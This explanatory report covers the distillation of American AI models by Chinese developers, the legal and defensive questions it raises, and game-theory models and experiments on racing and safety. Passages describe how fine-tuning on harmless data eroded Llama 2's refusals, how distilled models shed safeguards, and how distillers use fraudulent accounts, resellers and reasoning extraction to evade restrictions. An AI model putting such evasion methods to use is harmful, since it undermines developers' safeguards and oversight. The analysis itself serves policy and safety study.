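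Broad knowledge is harder to copy. In 2023 Arnav Gudibande, Eric Wallace and colleagues at Berkeley trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70 percent of these models' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But the models had barely improved on skills that the training examples hardly covered. They had mostly picked up ChatGPT's confident style. Today's distillers start with far stronger models and collect far more data, but they still have to ask about a skill to get examples of it.

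Even good answers don't always help the student model, because they can interact unpredictably with what it has already learned, according to *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. The memo also warns that distillation may do little for reinforcement learning. A teacher model can grade the student's attempts, but the student still has to make them, which takes chips. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in an April 2026 memorandum that the copies don't match the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

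US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that developers who distil American models "can never get ahead of us". That is roughly true of a company that only imitates, but one that distils to catch up and then does its own reinforcement learning could get ahead.

### Whether safeguards carry over

Unlike filters and identity checks, refusals could carry over to a student model if it were trained on enough of them. But a distiller collecting answers about fixing software has no reason to ask about nerve agents, and it will probably discard any refusals it gets as failed answers. Anthropic therefore considers distilled models unlikely to keep the original safeguards.

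Further training can also weaken a student model's existing refusals. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned one of Meta's Llama 2 models on an ordinary collection of harmless instructions. The share of harmful requests to which the model gave a fully harmful answer rose from 0.3 percent to about 16 percent.

A distiller can still add its own safeguards, or deliberately collect the teacher's refusals and train on them. Weak safeguards in a distilled model therefore result largely from its developer's choices. How much distillation itself contributes is an open question. Sokhansanj wants the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, to find out whether distillation transfers safeguards or removes them.

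### Sixteen million exchanges

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude through more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so all three were breaking its rules just by using the model.

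The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each. Spread over a month, that is 22 a day, which is normal for a programmer. Moonshot's accounts were busier. Anthropic counted only hundreds of them, so they must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each. But most of the accounts would have looked ordinary individually, and Anthropic found the campaigns by looking for patterns across many accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised traffic and thousands of near-identical prompts about the same narrow skill.

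Anthropic traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers. Some prompts from the accounts asked Claude to grade answers against a rubric. Others asked for harmless replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach DeepSeek's model to steer away from such topics. MiniMax was still copying Claude when Anthropic discovered it. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

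Only Anthropic can check its logs, and it used the same announcement to argue for export controls on chips, which would hold back its competitors. But other developers have made similar claims. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to get around its access restrictions and collect answers automatically, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*. Google has reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning, without naming the developer behind it.

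Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit that builds open models, estimates that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. CNAS compares this with the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1, and concludes that even a third of the total would be far larger. But the three companies didn't take equal shares. If DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were of average length, they contained 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than R1's fine-tuning set.

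Because DeepSeek's share was small, Sokhansanj suggested in July that it might have been doing no more than every AI company does. Newer figures make this harder to believe. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covered campaigns the company disrupted up to August. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports Anthropic's counts for five of the seven developers Anthropic accused. The counts cover different periods, so the last column converts them to daily rates.

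| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

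In two weeks of July, DeepSeek held about 80 times as many exchanges as Anthropic had attributed to it in February. Some of the traffic in the table may have been ordinary work, since Chinese programmers also use Claude to write software.

### The September 2026 advisory

On 8 September the US government made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), by the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI. The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". This is a much weaker charge than saying that the government directed the campaigns.

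The agencies say much of the traffic runs through "transfer stations", grey-market resellers that forward requests to American models and hide their origin. CNAS found them selling openly on Chinese shopping sites, where the leading reseller of Claude access had completed more than 50,000 transactions. One operator, CloseAI, lists banned accounts as an ordinary business expense. Many customers are programmers and researchers who only want to use a model they can't legally buy in China, and their requests help hide those of the distillers.

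The agencies' strongest claim is that distillation is the "core" of these companies' AI development and "not merely a supplement" to it. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns.

The entry on DeepSeek doesn't support the claim well. The agencies allege that DeepSeek distilled data from twelve American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train V3 and R1. But eight of those models came out after DeepSeek had first released both V3 (26 December 2024) and R1 (20 January 2025).

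| American model on the list | First available | First V3 or R1 update at least four weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3-0324, March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | R1-0528, May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.1-Terminus, September 2025 |
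| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

None of these eight can have helped to train the original V3 or R1. The agencies may have meant the later updates too, but then the period they give is wrong, because three of the models didn't exist until August or September 2025. Similarly, the entry on MiniMax lists Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, as a source for MiniMax's M2, which came out in October.

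That leaves GPT-4 and GPT-4o as possible sources for the original releases. A smaller relative may be another, since the names "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano" don't quite match any OpenAI model. R1 was remarkable for reasoning at length, which neither GPT-4 nor GPT-4o was built to do. OpenAI's o1 was built to do this, and observers compared R1 with it at the time, but o1 isn't on the list.

DeepSeek attributes R1's reasoning to reinforcement learning. In an experiment called R1-Zero, it trained the V3 base model by reinforcement learning without any worked solutions to imitate, and the model's score on the competition problems rose from 15.6 to 71 percent. DeepSeek's researchers told reviewers at *Nature*, which published the R1 paper in September 2025, that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that V3 had learned from web pages, some containing text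 written by other companies' models. This evidence makes distillation an unlikely explanation for R1's main advance, though it doesn't rule out deliberate distillation elsewhere in DeepSeek's work.

The agencies' argument about cost is better supported. They point out that DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 leaves out the cost of data. It also leaves out earlier research and failed experiments, as DeepSeek said when it published the figure.

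Nobody has produced an independent estimate of how much of China's AI progress is due to distillation. According to CNAS, a proper test would involve training the same Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. Outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and each run would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing test scores doesn't answer the question either, because Chinese models come closest to American ones in science and programming, which are easy to distil but are also the skills a company short of chips would work on first. Epoch AI has found that distillation improved some publicly available models on particular tests, but this doesn't show how much it helps at the frontier.

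CNAS argues that distillation must be helping, because capable companies in a competitive market would be unlikely to do it otherwise. It also cites a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai who urged Chinese companies to end their "reliance on shortcuts". But if distillation is cheap, it needn't save much to be worth doing. Anthropic charged $15 per million output tokens for its mid-range models in early 2026, so even 400 billion tokens would have cost $6 million.

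Four hundred billion tokens is also less than 3 percent of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek first trained V3. Distillation on the scale reported in February could not have supplied most of a model's general knowledge, but it could have supplied all the examples for the later fine-tuning that teaches a model to reason, write software and use tools. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would amount to trillions of tokens if they were as long as those in February. Distillation was probably important to at least some of the six by mid-2026, but it has not been shown to be the core of their work.

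### Is distillation theft?

American officials and companies often call distillation theft. Sokhansanj argues that the term is legally wrong, because a distiller never obtains the weights or the source code, and no form of intellectual property clearly covers what it does obtain. Copyright requires a human author, so it doesn't protect a model's answers as such. Distillation doesn't by itself copy a patented method. Trade secrets lose their protection once their owner discloses them publicly, and anyone with an account can see a model's answers.

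Sokhansanj thinks the clearest offence lies in how distillers gain access. Breaking a website's terms of service has generally not been a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law, since the Supreme Court narrowed it in 2021, but returning under a false name after the company has cut off access might be. CNAS adds that using fraudulent credentials may amount to wire fraud. IAPS, which calls distillation "IP theft at scale", concedes that treating a model's capabilities as a trade secret would be a novel interpretation.

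The trade-secret argument may have grown stronger since Sokhansanj wrote. He acknowledged that the case would be different if distillers could obtain a model's full private reasoning, but said there was no evidence that they could. In October, Anthropic reported that new defences had cut the amount of reasoning extracted through its platform by a factor of 10 to 100. So distillers had been getting at least some reasoning that Anthropic was trying to protect, though a court might not consider it a trade secret.

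If distillation itself were treated as theft, American developers could gain a new right to stop others, including small American companies and academics, from learning from their models' answers. Courts can punish people for using fake accounts without restricting distillation if the offence is fraudulent access.

China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless in a statement on 9 September, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes US groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry said that distillation is a neutral technique developers everywhere use to learn from one another, and that, to protect a monopoly on computing power and data, Washington is treating it as an attack. The ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to act against Chinese companies. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed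 China's progress to self-reliance. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to questions, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

The ministry also accused the United States of double standards because American companies distil Chinese models. They do, but Chinese developers publish the weights of those models, often under licences that allow distillation. Elon Musk's testimony in his lawsuit against OpenAI is more awkward for the American side. He acknowledged that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to at least some extent and said that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies".

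American developers also trained their models on books, articles and software written by people who never agreed to it. In June 2025 a federal judge, William Alsup, ruled that training Claude on books was fair use, but that Anthropic had no right to build a library of pirated copies. Anthropic later agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. Alsup's distinction between learning from material and how a company acquires it is close to Sokhansanj's. A developer that relies on the fair use part of the ruling is in a weak position to call it theft when a rival trains on its model's answers.

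The charge of hypocrisy doesn't change the security risk, though. A model that can find flaws in hospital software is just as dangerous whether or not the developer of the model it was copied from behaved well. Anthropic says Zhipu distilled the hacking skills of leading American models.

### Defences and their cost

Developers defend themselves mainly by looking for unusual accounts. They can examine the prompts an account sends, who pays for it, where its requests come from and how its behaviour changes over time. Transfer stations can disguise most of these, but not the prompts, because the model has to process them to answer.

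A developer can also make its model's answers less useful for training a student model by hiding the reasoning or showing only a summary. The NSA, CISA and FBI go further and recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers. A distiller that doesn't notice wastes its money, though the agencies say some already check the quality of what they collect.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) gives early evidence that the company's newest measures reduced the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. The company restricts how new API accounts can handle Claude's earlier reasoning and blocks requests that try to extract the reasoning. It has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack. Anthropic measured the reduction itself, on its own platform, so the figures can't show how much of the lost data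 distillers replaced from other companies' models.

These defences also burden honest users. Some developers had to rewrite software that worked with Claude, and Anthropic's filter wrongly blocks up to one harmless request in a thousand. Because honest requests vastly outnumber those from distillers, even this low error rate can mean that most blocked requests are honest. If a thousand out of every million requests came from distillers and the filter caught 950 of them, it would also block up to 999 honest requests. Since 24 September Anthropic has charged for blocked requests to make repeated attempts expensive, so honest customers may pay for requests that were wrongly blocked.

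When the system mistakes a legitimate customer for someone trying to copy the model, altering the answer could do more harm than blocking it. A customer whose request fails knows to try again or complain, but a chemist who receives a slightly worse answer might rely on it.

Distillers also pay for the outputs they copy, which gives developers a financial reason to tolerate them. Anthropic says it turned down trillions of tokens' worth of business and gave up meaningful revenue. It wants other developers to adopt similar defences, because distillers shut out of Claude can move to a less protected model. The capabilities they copy into their own models can then spread further, since other companies are free to distil a Chinese model with open weights.

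Companies could spot more campaigns by sharing information, because a distiller that divides its requests among OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud and Amazon's lets each company see only some of them. But competitors that exchange information about customers risk breaking antitrust law, and a federal privacy law, the Stored Communications Act, limits what they may disclose. CNAS suggests sharing coded fingerprints of suspicious prompts, which would let companies find matches without revealing the text. Cloud companies have also made promises to customers that limit sharing. Amazon says it won't share prompts or answers with the model's developer, and a hospital that handles patient records may have chosen Amazon for that reason.

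## What do game theory and experiments say about racing and safety?

When a rival gains ground through theft or distillation, the leader's head start shrinks and it has less time for testing. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is one way to work out how much safety a company gives up under that pressure. A game theorist writes down what each competitor wants and looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor can gain by changing only its own.

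### How much safety a lead buys

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

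In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values winning safely at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*. They call *e* enmity, and it measures how much the team minds losing. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader's safety is *s*, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − *D* to overtake, so winning would be worth about *s* − *D* to it. Staying behind is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up stays behind as long as (1 − *e*)*s* is at least *s* − *D*, which means *s* is no more than *D*/*e*. The leader can therefore set its safety as high as *D*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, without being overtaken.

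With a lead of 0.3 and *e* = 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If the teams mind losing only half as much (*e* = 0.5), safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40 percent. If a leak lets the runner-up copy enough to cut the lead from 0.3 to 0.1, a leader with *e* = 1 lowers its safety to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90 percent, even though no team has become more hostile or careless by nature.

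Teams could also lower *e* by agreeing to share the winnings. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies a pledge by every firm to give away part of any enormous profit from AI. If the firms valued the donations as highly as their own profits, a pledge of half would reduce *e* from 1 to 0.5, with the same effect on safety as before. The benefit would be smaller if they valued the donations less. The pledge would also have to hold after one firm wins, when that firm may be powerful enough to ignore a court.

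Nobody knows the size of the lead beforehand in most races, so Armstrong and colleagues also average over random capabilities. The table applies their formulas to teams with *e* = 1 whose capabilities range from 0 to 2, so capability can count for up to twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
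| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. An exception occurs when teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more competitors.

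More surprisingly, information can make teams less safe. Two teams that know nothing about their chances both choose full safety, while two that know everything about them cut precautions whenever the race is close. But the teams in this model choose once and can't respond to what they see, and the result changes when they can, so it would be rash to conclude that AI companies should hide their progress from each other.

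### Stopping only if the rival stops

At Davos in January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic said they would favour a pause if everyone else paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) try to explain why.

In their model, two firms develop a technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. A firm's profit grows with its own technology and shrinks as its rival's advances. As long as either firm is still developing, a disaster could end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, that risk is gone and each keeps earning from what it has built.

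Each firm keeps developing whatever its rival does if the risk is low compared with the extra profit from continuing, but if the risk is high, its best choice depends on what the rival does. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations, development brings disaster after one unit of time on average, a firm's profit grows at a rate of 0.5 with its own progress and shrinks at a rate of 0.25 with its rival's, and the discount rate is 0.1. The table shows the value of each choice to one firm, as a multiple of its current rate of profit.

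| | Rival stops now | Rival never stops |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm stops now** | 10 | 0.74 |
| **Firm never stops** | 1.67 | 1.18 |

In this game, a firm wants to stop if its rival stops and to race if its rival races. This differs from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Stopping alone is the worst outcome for a firm, because the rival still creates the danger and also takes the customers.

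When each firm sees immediately that the other has stopped, every equilibrium ends with both stopping, because the first to stop knows that its rival will notice and then want to stop too. When detection is slow, a firm that stops may lose years of profit, or everything, before its rival finds out. If detection is slow enough, endless racing is also an equilibrium, though there are still equilibria in which both firms stop.

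In the illustration, "slow enough" means an average delay of 15 units of time, far longer than the race is likely to last, because stopping together is so much better than racing. When the two payoffs are closer, a shorter delay can sustain an endless race. With a disaster rate of 0.55 and a discount rate of 0.3, stopping together is worth only twice as much as racing, and an average delay of two units is enough.

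In this model, distrust does more damage than delayed news. Each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops, whatever it sees, and news takes two units of time on average to arrive. With the first set of numbers, every equilibrium is a race to disaster unless each firm believes there is at least a 9 percent chance that its rival is reasonable. With the second set, the minimum is 79 percent. The model therefore gives no general figure for how much trust two companies need, let alone the US and Chinese governments, but it shows that the requirement rises steeply when the gain from stopping together is modest.

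Faster detection doesn't always help firms that distrust each other. Each would prefer to stop only after seeing proof that the other has stopped, and faster news makes waiting more attractive. In Fudenberg and Koh's illustration, at one low level of trust (about 8 percent), the firms can agree to stop together if news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive. Between 2.3 and 0.56 units, both prefer to wait and the race never ends. Below 0.56 units, one firm can gain by stopping first. When trust is low, partial transparency could therefore be worse than none.

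All of this assumes that the danger ends when development ends. If a finished model stays dangerous, the firms bear its risk whether or not they stop, so only the additional risk from going further gives them a reason to stop. A high but steady risk therefore gives them no reason to stop.

### Keeping pace with safety research

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a second model, in which firms can slow down and speed up again, and a safety threshold rises at a fixed speed as research improves. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. If that firm goes above it, a disaster can end both firms' profits at any time, even during a pause, until the threshold catches up. Pacing means advancing exactly as fast as the threshold rises.

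Suppose safety advances at half the firms' top speed. If both firms race at top speed, each firm's own progress adds 0.30 to its annual profit growth rate and its rival's progress subtracts 0.20, so profits grow at a rate of 0.10. The discount rate is 0.15. If both firms keep pace with safety, profits grow at half that rate, 0.05, and each firm is worth 1/(0.15 − 0.05), or 10 times its current annual profit. If both race from the threshold, each is worth 1/(0.15 − 0.10 + *h*) times its current annual profit, where *h* is the constant yearly rate of disaster above the threshold. This multiple is 20 when there is no danger, 10 when *h* is 0.05, and 6.7 when *h* is 0.10. The firms therefore do better if both pace than if both race once *h* exceeds 0.05.

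Pacing is then also an equilibrium, as long as each firm can see what the other is doing. Both firms keep to the safe speed because each knows that the other would start racing if it sped up. Racing is the only punishment available to them, since the model doesn't include sabotage. But racing is still an equilibrium. At *h* = 0.10 both firms would rather be pacing, but neither can be sure that the other will slow down, and a firm that slows down alone gives up profit and gains no safety, because its rival still pushes the technology past the threshold.

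The racing equilibrium disappears only when *h* exceeds 0.15, half of the 0.30 that a firm gains from its own progress. Above that level, a firm slightly ahead would slow down for a while even if its rival never did. The threshold is higher when more of a firm's profit comes at its rival's expense, so a race that neither firm wants can continue at higher levels of danger. If a firm's own progress raised its profit by 0.60 and its rival's progress lowered it by 0.50, joint growth would still be 0.10 and pacing would still become better than racing at an *h* of 0.05, but racing could persist until *h* reached 0.30.

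Pacing is easier to sustain when safety research is faster. If safety research moves at 80 percent of the firms' top speed instead of half, the two limits in the original example fall from 0.05 and 0.15 to 0.02 and 0.06, because firms give up less growth while waiting for safety. It also helps to start early. If capabilities are already far above the threshold, safety takes so long to catch up that the leader prefers to keep racing, even if pacing would have worked from a lower starting point.

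Hidden progress makes pacing harder. AI companies use new models internally before they release them, so a rival may notice a change of speed only after a delay. During that time, a firm that cheats by speeding up can build a lead that the rival's response won't remove. In the example with *h* = 0.10, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that cheating is worthwhile only if the delay exceeds 5.8 years. With *h* = 0.06, where pacing is only slightly better than racing, the limit is one year. If profits, dangers and discount rates were all rescaled to a timeline five times as fast, the limits would be a fifth as long, or about ten weeks in the second case. Below *h* = 0.05, firms wouldn't pace even if they could see each other's progress perfectly.

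One remedy is to let an outside evaluator, such as the non-profit METR, track a company's internal models and report how capable they are. This would conflict with some of the measures developers take against spies. Compartmentalizing information and closing buildings to outsiders make it harder to steal a training method, but also harder for a competitor to check that nobody is racing in secret. If rivals trusted the evaluator, they could learn how capable a model is without learning how the company achieved it.

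### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantitatively models a race between three developers during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer reserves 5 percent of its computing power for safety and divides the rest between capability research and serving customers. Going slower gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but it also prolongs exposure to models that are already dangerous.

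| Who is choosing the speed | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing developers | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing developers | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing developers | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three developers, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
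| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and also assumes the 50 percent share. The model's one free setting is how strongly the market rewards an early finish, and Gan adjusts it until three racing developers choose 50 percent. The 69 months follow from those assumptions. The comparison therefore shows how much a common rule would slow this imagined race, but it can't be used to predict how long a real takeoff would last.

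The racing developers move so much faster for two reasons. First, each developer's research endangers all three businesses, but the developer counts only the loss of its own, a third of the total. The risk to the others is called the hazard externality. Second, finishing early makes a developer more likely to lead the market. A common rule slows all the developers equally, so it doesn't change their odds of winning.

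In the model, one more month of delay is worth accepting only if it removes enough of the accumulated danger, and both forces raise that threshold. Under a common rule, the threshold is 0.25 percent, which is enough to make up for receiving profits later. For a racing developer, it is 8.3 percent, or 33 times as high. The hazard externality adds 0.5 percentage points, and the prize adds the other 7.5.

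The prize's share of the increase in the chance of catastrophe depends on whether Gan removes the prize or the hazard externality first. Removing the prize first lowers the chance from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the way to the level under the common rule. Removing the hazard externality first lowers it to 33 percent, which leaves only 39 percent of the improvement attributable to the prize. The order matters because each force magnifies the other. A developer that ignores two thirds of the danger will take more risks for the same prize. Averaged over the two orders, the prize accounts for 65 percent of the gap. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the prize's average share drops to 44 percent, and the hazard externality accounts for more of the gap than the prize does.

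Even the common rule maximises only the developers' combined profits. It leaves out everyone else, including the hospitals and patients who would have suffered most from Alder's shortened tests. Counting the public's losses would favour going slower still, while counting the benefits of earlier medicines and cheaper services would favour going faster. The calculation therefore doesn't show what speed would be best for society.

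Restraint by one developer achieves much less than a common rule. When one of the three cuts its research to 0.06 percent of computing power, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. That reduction in risk is 27 percent of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. But if the prize were smaller compared with the rest of the business, a small cut in research by one developer would make the others speed up.

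Developers also partly offset better safety research by racing faster. If safety research became 25 percent more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent at an unchanged speed, but only to 66 percent once developers sped up. Gan expects the safety audits in the White House Accord of September 2026 to be limited in a similar way, since the accord lets each company choose its own speed.

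The model's oddest result is that developers would slow to the pace of the common rule if every developer published all its capability findings immediately. None could get ahead, so they would have nothing to gain from moving faster. They would also advance together, so each would face the full effect of its own research on the danger rather than a third of it.

No developer works like this. The Chinese companies that publish their models' weights keep much of their training knowledge to themselves, and a finding published three months late gives its owner a three-month lead. The model also counts only loss of control over AI as a catastrophe, so it leaves out misuse, such as a criminal gang using published findings to build a weapon. The result is a reason to think about the incentives that secrecy creates, but a poor argument for publishing dangerous capabilities.

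In the table, each new developer brings its own full supply of chips, but the total danger at a given speed stays the same regardless of the number of developers. If each new developer adds its own danger instead, developers may devote less of their computing power to research as their number grows. Total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates as the number of developers increases from one to five.

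Under some plausible assumptions, no prize setting in the model makes three developers choose 50 percent. This happens if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, or if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the chance of catastrophe are 5 to 10 percent, but those estimates don't assume a race at full speed, and such a race should raise the chance.

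### What people do in a race game

Equilibria describe players who calculate perfectly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) observed how people behaved in a simple race. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website for online studies, and told each to act as a company competing with one other company. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, gave Han a grant for the work.

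In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also gave a higher payoff in every round, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a one in five chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, or the two shared them if they were level.

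A winner who had played Unsafe could lose everything. The chance rose with how often they had played it, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent for someone who had never played Safe. The loser didn't face this risk. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions: people would play Safe more often when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and people who liked risk in a separate gambling task would play Unsafe more often.

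Both predictions failed. The researchers detected no difference between the 60 and 90 percent groups, and the gambling task didn't predict who played Unsafe. They added the 10 percent group later.

The rules may help explain the first failure. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the average length, and one player always chooses Safe. If the other does too, each gets 59 points. If the other plays Unsafe just once, they win, but face a chance of losing everything equal to a ninth of the maximum. Their expected score is about 103 points in the 60 percent group and 99 in the 90 percent group. A narrow lead is worth so much and adds so little risk that the higher maximum makes little difference to a player who wants only to stay just ahead.

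Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, who had played in 172 pairs. The clearest was that when a player was level with the rival and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. Players who began with Unsafe were also more likely to choose it later.

The effect in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step a player was behind raised their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant when the analysis accounted for players' first moves (*p* = 0.048), but not otherwise (*p* = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates point slightly the other way, with those further ahead more inclined to choose Unsafe again.

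These patterns came from an exploratory search, which can turn up patterns by chance, so they need testing in a new experiment. They also don't prove that one player's move caused the other's, because both players had been reacting to each other since the first round. Still, people who copy an unsafe rival act roughly like the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model when those firms race because their rival races.

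In the experiment, Unsafe play endangered only the person who chose it. If part of the loss fell on the other player or a bystander, selfish players would have less reason to be careful, but considerate ones might have more. The experiment doesn't test which effect would be stronger. Companies and governments also differ from individuals playing online because they have lawyers, boards, voters and shareholders, and years in which to change course.

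### Unequal rivals and ordinary harm

The competitors in these models are more alike than real ones. They all want the same things, and in the models of Fudenberg and Koh and of Gan, they can also move at the same top speed. Real American developers have several times the computing power of Chinese ones. Armstrong and colleagues let teams differ in capability, and in their formula the leader's distance from its closest rival limits its safety. For OpenAI or Anthropic, that rival may well be the other company or Google. Export controls that hold China back would then leave the pressure to cut tests largely unchanged, unless the American companies also had an agreement among themselves.

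Copying affects the race in two opposite ways. If the winner takes the whole prize no matter how narrow its lead, a follower that catches up by distillation makes the leader less safe, as in the case where *D* fell from 0.3 to 0.1. But if followers can always copy a new capability within weeks, a lead is worth less, so companies have less reason to hurry. Which effect is stronger depends on how much a company can earn before its new capability is copied, and none of the models estimates that.

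In the models, both firms also have the same correct estimate of the danger, but in practice developers disagree about it. In the pacing example, a company that estimated the yearly rate of disaster at 0.10 would want to pace. One that estimated it at 0.03 would value joint racing at 12.5 times its current profit and joint pacing at 10 times, so it would race even if its competitor promised restraint. Shared measurements of danger may therefore matter as much as visibility.

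Governments are even harder to fit into these models. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China, but the players in their model maximise profit, and a state may care more about its rank than its wealth. Armstrong and colleagues leave out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, and a government that feared conquest might come close to that preference.

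The most important limit of all three theories is that firms hold back only because a catastrophe would destroy their own business. An attack on a hospital with a leaked or poorly guarded model wouldn't do that. The developer might face lawsuits and bad publicity, but in most cases it would carry on, as would its competitors. The danger it takes into account is therefore close to zero, and at that level Fudenberg and Koh's firms race even when they can see everything their rival does. Self-interest might lead companies to agree to slow down to avoid their own extinction, but it gives them much less reason to do so to prevent harm to other people.

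## Have developers loosened their safeguards because of competition?

In the game theorists' models, firms give up precautions when a rival gets close. Showing that a real developer has done this requires three things. The developer must have weakened a safeguard, or a promise to introduce one. Its own words, inside accounts or the timing must indicate that a rival's conduct was the reason. And other explanations must be less likely. A developer may drop a test because it has a better one, or skip a precaution because it misjudged its own model. It may also want the revenue sooner, as a company with no rivals would.

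Many experts believe that competition has led developers to loosen their safeguards. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks. Competition that leads developers to release unsafe systems tied for the most severe, with an estimated 16.6 percent chance of catastrophe within five years. These ratings are opinions, and the record of what developers have done is less complete. Changes to published policies are easy to trace, but most of what outsiders know about how long developers test their systems comes from anonymous employees.

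### Anthropic's promise to pause

Most frontier developers have a safety framework, a document that lists the dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research institute GovAI.

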